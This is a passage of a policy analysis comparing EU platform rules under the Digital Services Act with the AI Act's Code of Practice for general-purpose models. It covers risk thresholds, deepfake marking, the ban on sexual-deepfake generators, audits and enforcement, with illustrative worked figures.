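| – | 5.1(6) Give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour | None |
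| – | 5.1(8) Use new methods, such as stopping a model from undermining its other safeguards | None |
| – | Commitment 6: protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | None |
| – | 4.2 Withhold, withdraw or recall the model | None as a general duty |

The measures that match closely cover work that any operator of complex software has to do, such as testing systems, running classifiers and recording who is responsible for what. But a platform would often use measure (d) to change what it recommends, which has no equivalent in a chatbot. Measure (c) is also partly about how quickly and how well a platform handles complaints, and dangerous answers in private chats rarely prompt complaints.

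The loose matches serve similar purposes but give companies different amounts of control. A platform can close the account of someone who breaks its terms, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce a licence that way. Staged access also excludes some people, which changing an interface rarely does.

Some gaps exist because the two texts cover different risks. The DSA covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, gender-based violence, public health, minors and wellbeing. The Code requires every signatory to examine four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Trusted flaggers help with the DSA's risks. They are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as good at spotting illegal content, and platforms must give their notices priority.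 They would do little to stop someone using a chatbot to make a pathogen, because they can't see what people ask it.

The chapter lacks child-protection measures for another reason. It covers models, not the products companies build on them, and an age check is part of a product. A chatbot that the Commission hasn't designated under the DSA may therefore be subject to neither measure (j) nor an equivalent in the Code.

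Article 35 has no equivalent to withholding a model, although measure (a) is broad enough to cover withdrawing a feature, as with TikTok Lite. Article 34 requires a service to assess risks before it launches a function likely to have a critical effect on them, but it doesn't require the service to hold the function back if the remaining risk is above some limit. Measure 4.2 of the Code does require this for models.

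### Effective measures or acceptable risk

Article 35 requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to the risks the service has found. The service must give particular consideration to how the measures affect fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. The article does not set a level to which the service must reduce risk.

In the earlier election example, a rumour about polling hours stops 100 people from voting, and demoting the ten most-viewed posts would let 72 of them vote. Deleting every post that mentions polling hours would let nearly all 100 vote but would also remove the city's own announcements. A platform could defend demotion as proportionate even though 28 people still don't vote. It would have a harder time explaining why it hadn't also added a label, since a label restricts speech very little.

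The Code starts from the risk that remains after the safeguards:

1. The company divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It describes the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
3. It estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, adds a safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable under its criteria.
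4. If the risk is unacceptable, the company strengthens its safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and assesses the risk again before going ahead.

The safety margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the developer in the bioweapon example has set a limit of 300 added deaths a year and estimates 250 with its safeguards in place. Without a margin, it could go ahead. But if the true figure could be up to 50% above its estimate, it should assume 375 deaths, which is over the limit. It would then need to reduce the risk until its estimate is 200 or lower.

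Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as to putting it on the market, so signatories also need to justify what their own staff do with a model they have withheld. The GPT-6.1 Astra case left this question open.

The Code gives less weight than the DSA to people whom a safeguard blocks by mistake. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but includes no separate test of their effect on users' rights. One of the Code's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its commitments) encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting biomedical uses, but a company could probably still satisfy Measure 5.1 with a filter as broad as Fable 5's original biology block. An Article 35 assessment would also cover how the filter hindered doctors and students.

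Each standard suits the harms it was written for. A platform can't sensibly set an acceptable number of lies about an election, so it makes sense to judge it on whether it has done what it reasonably can. For a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, doing everything reasonable may still leave too much risk, so a developer needs a limit at which it stops. The Code's weakness is that the developer proposes this limit itself. A generous limit makes almost any model acceptable, so the reasons for the limit deserve as much scrutiny as the test results.

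### Marks that a generator makes and a platform shows

The AI Act's marking duties connect the two families of measures. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires professional users of such systems to disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for satire and art. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2). COBALT, a law firm, notes that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code covers marking.

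Measure (k) of the DSA involves making deepfakes that falsely appear authentic "distinguishable through prominent markings" on the largest services and giving users an easy way to flag them.

Suppose someone generates a video of a mayor announcing that the polls have closed. The generator puts a hidden mark in the file, and the platform's software detects it at upload, so even the first viewer sees a label. This avoids the delay that weakens Community Notes.

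If the user removes the mark or generates the video with an open-weight model that adds none, the platform needs a classifier or a complaint to identify the video as AI-generated. Even an intact mark shows only that AI made the video, and experiments by Altay and Gilardi suggest that labelling content as AI-generated reduces belief in it much less than labelling it as false. A platform should treat the mark as a reason to check the mayor's claim quickly, since the label alone may not correct it.

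### The ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which can cover police work and tests of whether a system complies.

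A company breaks the rules if it puts a system on the market whose "intended purpose" is to make such material. It also breaks them if it puts a system on the market for which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards".

| System | Likely result |
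|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Banned because of its purpose |
| A general image editor that regularly does this on request and has no effective filter | Banned because it lacks safeguards |
| The same editor with filters that reliably stop it, run by a company that fixes reported gaps | Allowed |
| An open-weight image model that does this only after substantial retraining | Probably allowed, but not a version that someone retrains for this purpose and puts on the market |

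For the second case, the European Union gives examples of safeguards in recital 12. Most are capability controls: cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. The last example, notice and action, comes from platform law and requires a company to respond when someone reports a problem. Under the recital, the safeguards also depend on how a company releases its system, so a website operator may be expected to correct more problems than a developer whose files people have already downloaded.

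This ban covers small services as well as large ones, so it reaches many of the undressing sites that Shultz and colleagues found to be outside the DSA's strictest rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the AI Act also applies to providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market. Enforcing the ban against an anonymous site abroad will still be difficult, and the authorities may have to rely on hosts, payment firms and search engines.

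The definition leaves out a lot of degrading material. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis would probably have been lawful under point (ba). The DSA could still apply to them, whether or not each picture is illegal, because its list of risks includes gender-based violence and harm to wellbeing.

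The ban may also not cover the person who makes the picture. It prohibits use by a "deployer" who intends to create the material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone at home who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph would probably not break this rule, although he might break criminal or privacy law. The ban therefore mainly affects suppliers. Targeting them is sensible because one supplier can serve thousands of such users, and a breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

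### Who has signed, who checks and who enforces

On 9 September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta wasn't on the list, nor were Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models featured in the discussion of displacement. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act if it puts a model on the EU market, but it has to prove compliance in another way.

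The number of signatures overstates how many companies the safety chapter affects. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs said they wrote it assuming that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the chairs warned that this threshold might soon cover too many models.

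Outside checks work differently under the two laws. Each year, an auditor gives a very large platform or search engine one of three opinions on its compliance with the DSA: positive, positive with comments, or negative. To protect the auditor's independence, the European Union forbids fees that depend on the result and requires a change of firm after ten consecutive years. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the service has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to say how it will follow them or why it won't. The service must publish its risk assessment, its measures and the audit report within three months of receiving the report, but may leave out confidential information.

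The Code relies more on people who test the model. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. They must send a full report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but have to publish at most a summary. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the final score.

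An auditor may confirm that a platform followed its procedures without finding out whether they reduced the harm, and an evaluator who gets past a model's safeguards may still not know whether the company keeps its other promises. Regulators could usefully borrow from each system by having DSA auditors run more tests and by publishing more of what model developers report.

Regulators have not yet given platforms a list of approved measures. Under the DSA, the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, is to report each year on the main risks and best practices. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's communications regulator, says the Board's first report presents "effective measures" against risks such as child abuse material, dangerous products and addictive design. But the Board has declined to call these measures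 good practice, so a platform can't cite the report as proof that one of them works.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and recall them began only a year later. It can now also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has held its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time for courts to have settled what counts as an acceptable risk.

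### One service that files under both laws

ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026, will face the full DSA duties from January 2027. Suppose OpenAI then gives its search function a new, more capable model and a tool that edits the pictures it finds. The company would have four main jobs:

1. Before putting the model on the market, send the AI Office a report on it. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion and how OpenAI protects the weights.
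2. Before launching the picture tool, assess its effect on risks such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children if that effect is likely to be critical. OpenAI then chooses measures under Article 35.
3. Give the tool adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and mark its output as artificial.
4. After the launch, keep monitoring the model, give evaluators access, pay for the yearly DSA audit and publish the results.

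The same test can serve several of these purposes, but a different part of the result matters most under each law. Suppose people make a million edits a day, and 2,000 of them are attempts to undress a real person. The table uses invented figures to compare two settings for the filter.

| Setting | Undressing attempts stopped | Deepfakes made each day | Harmless edits blocked each day |
|---|---|---|---|
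| Ordinary | 98% | 40 | 9,980 |
| Strict | 99.5% | 10 | 49,900 |

For the ban, the third column matters most, because the main question is whether the filter reliably prevents deepfakes. Article 35 also requires OpenAI to consider the last column. The strict setting prevents 30 deepfakes a day but adds 39,920 wrong blocks, or about 1,330 for each deepfake. A sexual deepfake is plausibly more than 1,330 times as bad as a failed edit, so OpenAI could defend the strict setting under both laws. It should still check whether the blocks fall mainly on one group, such as swimwear shops or doctors who work with medical pictures.

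The model report to the AI Office might cover these figures only briefly, because sexual deepfakes aren't among the Code's four specified risks. It would concentrate on questions such as whether the model helps people make weapons. OpenAI therefore can't submit its DSA assessment in place of the model report, or vice versa.

The European Commission would enforce both laws, but in separate cases. Its AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against the provider of an AI system built into a very large search engine. Under Recital 32, examination of the system starts with the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit, and the Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion. However, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI refuses, they may have to request the same filter results twice. If both investigations end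 in fines for the same conduct, the authorities must take the first fine into account so that the total stays proportionate.
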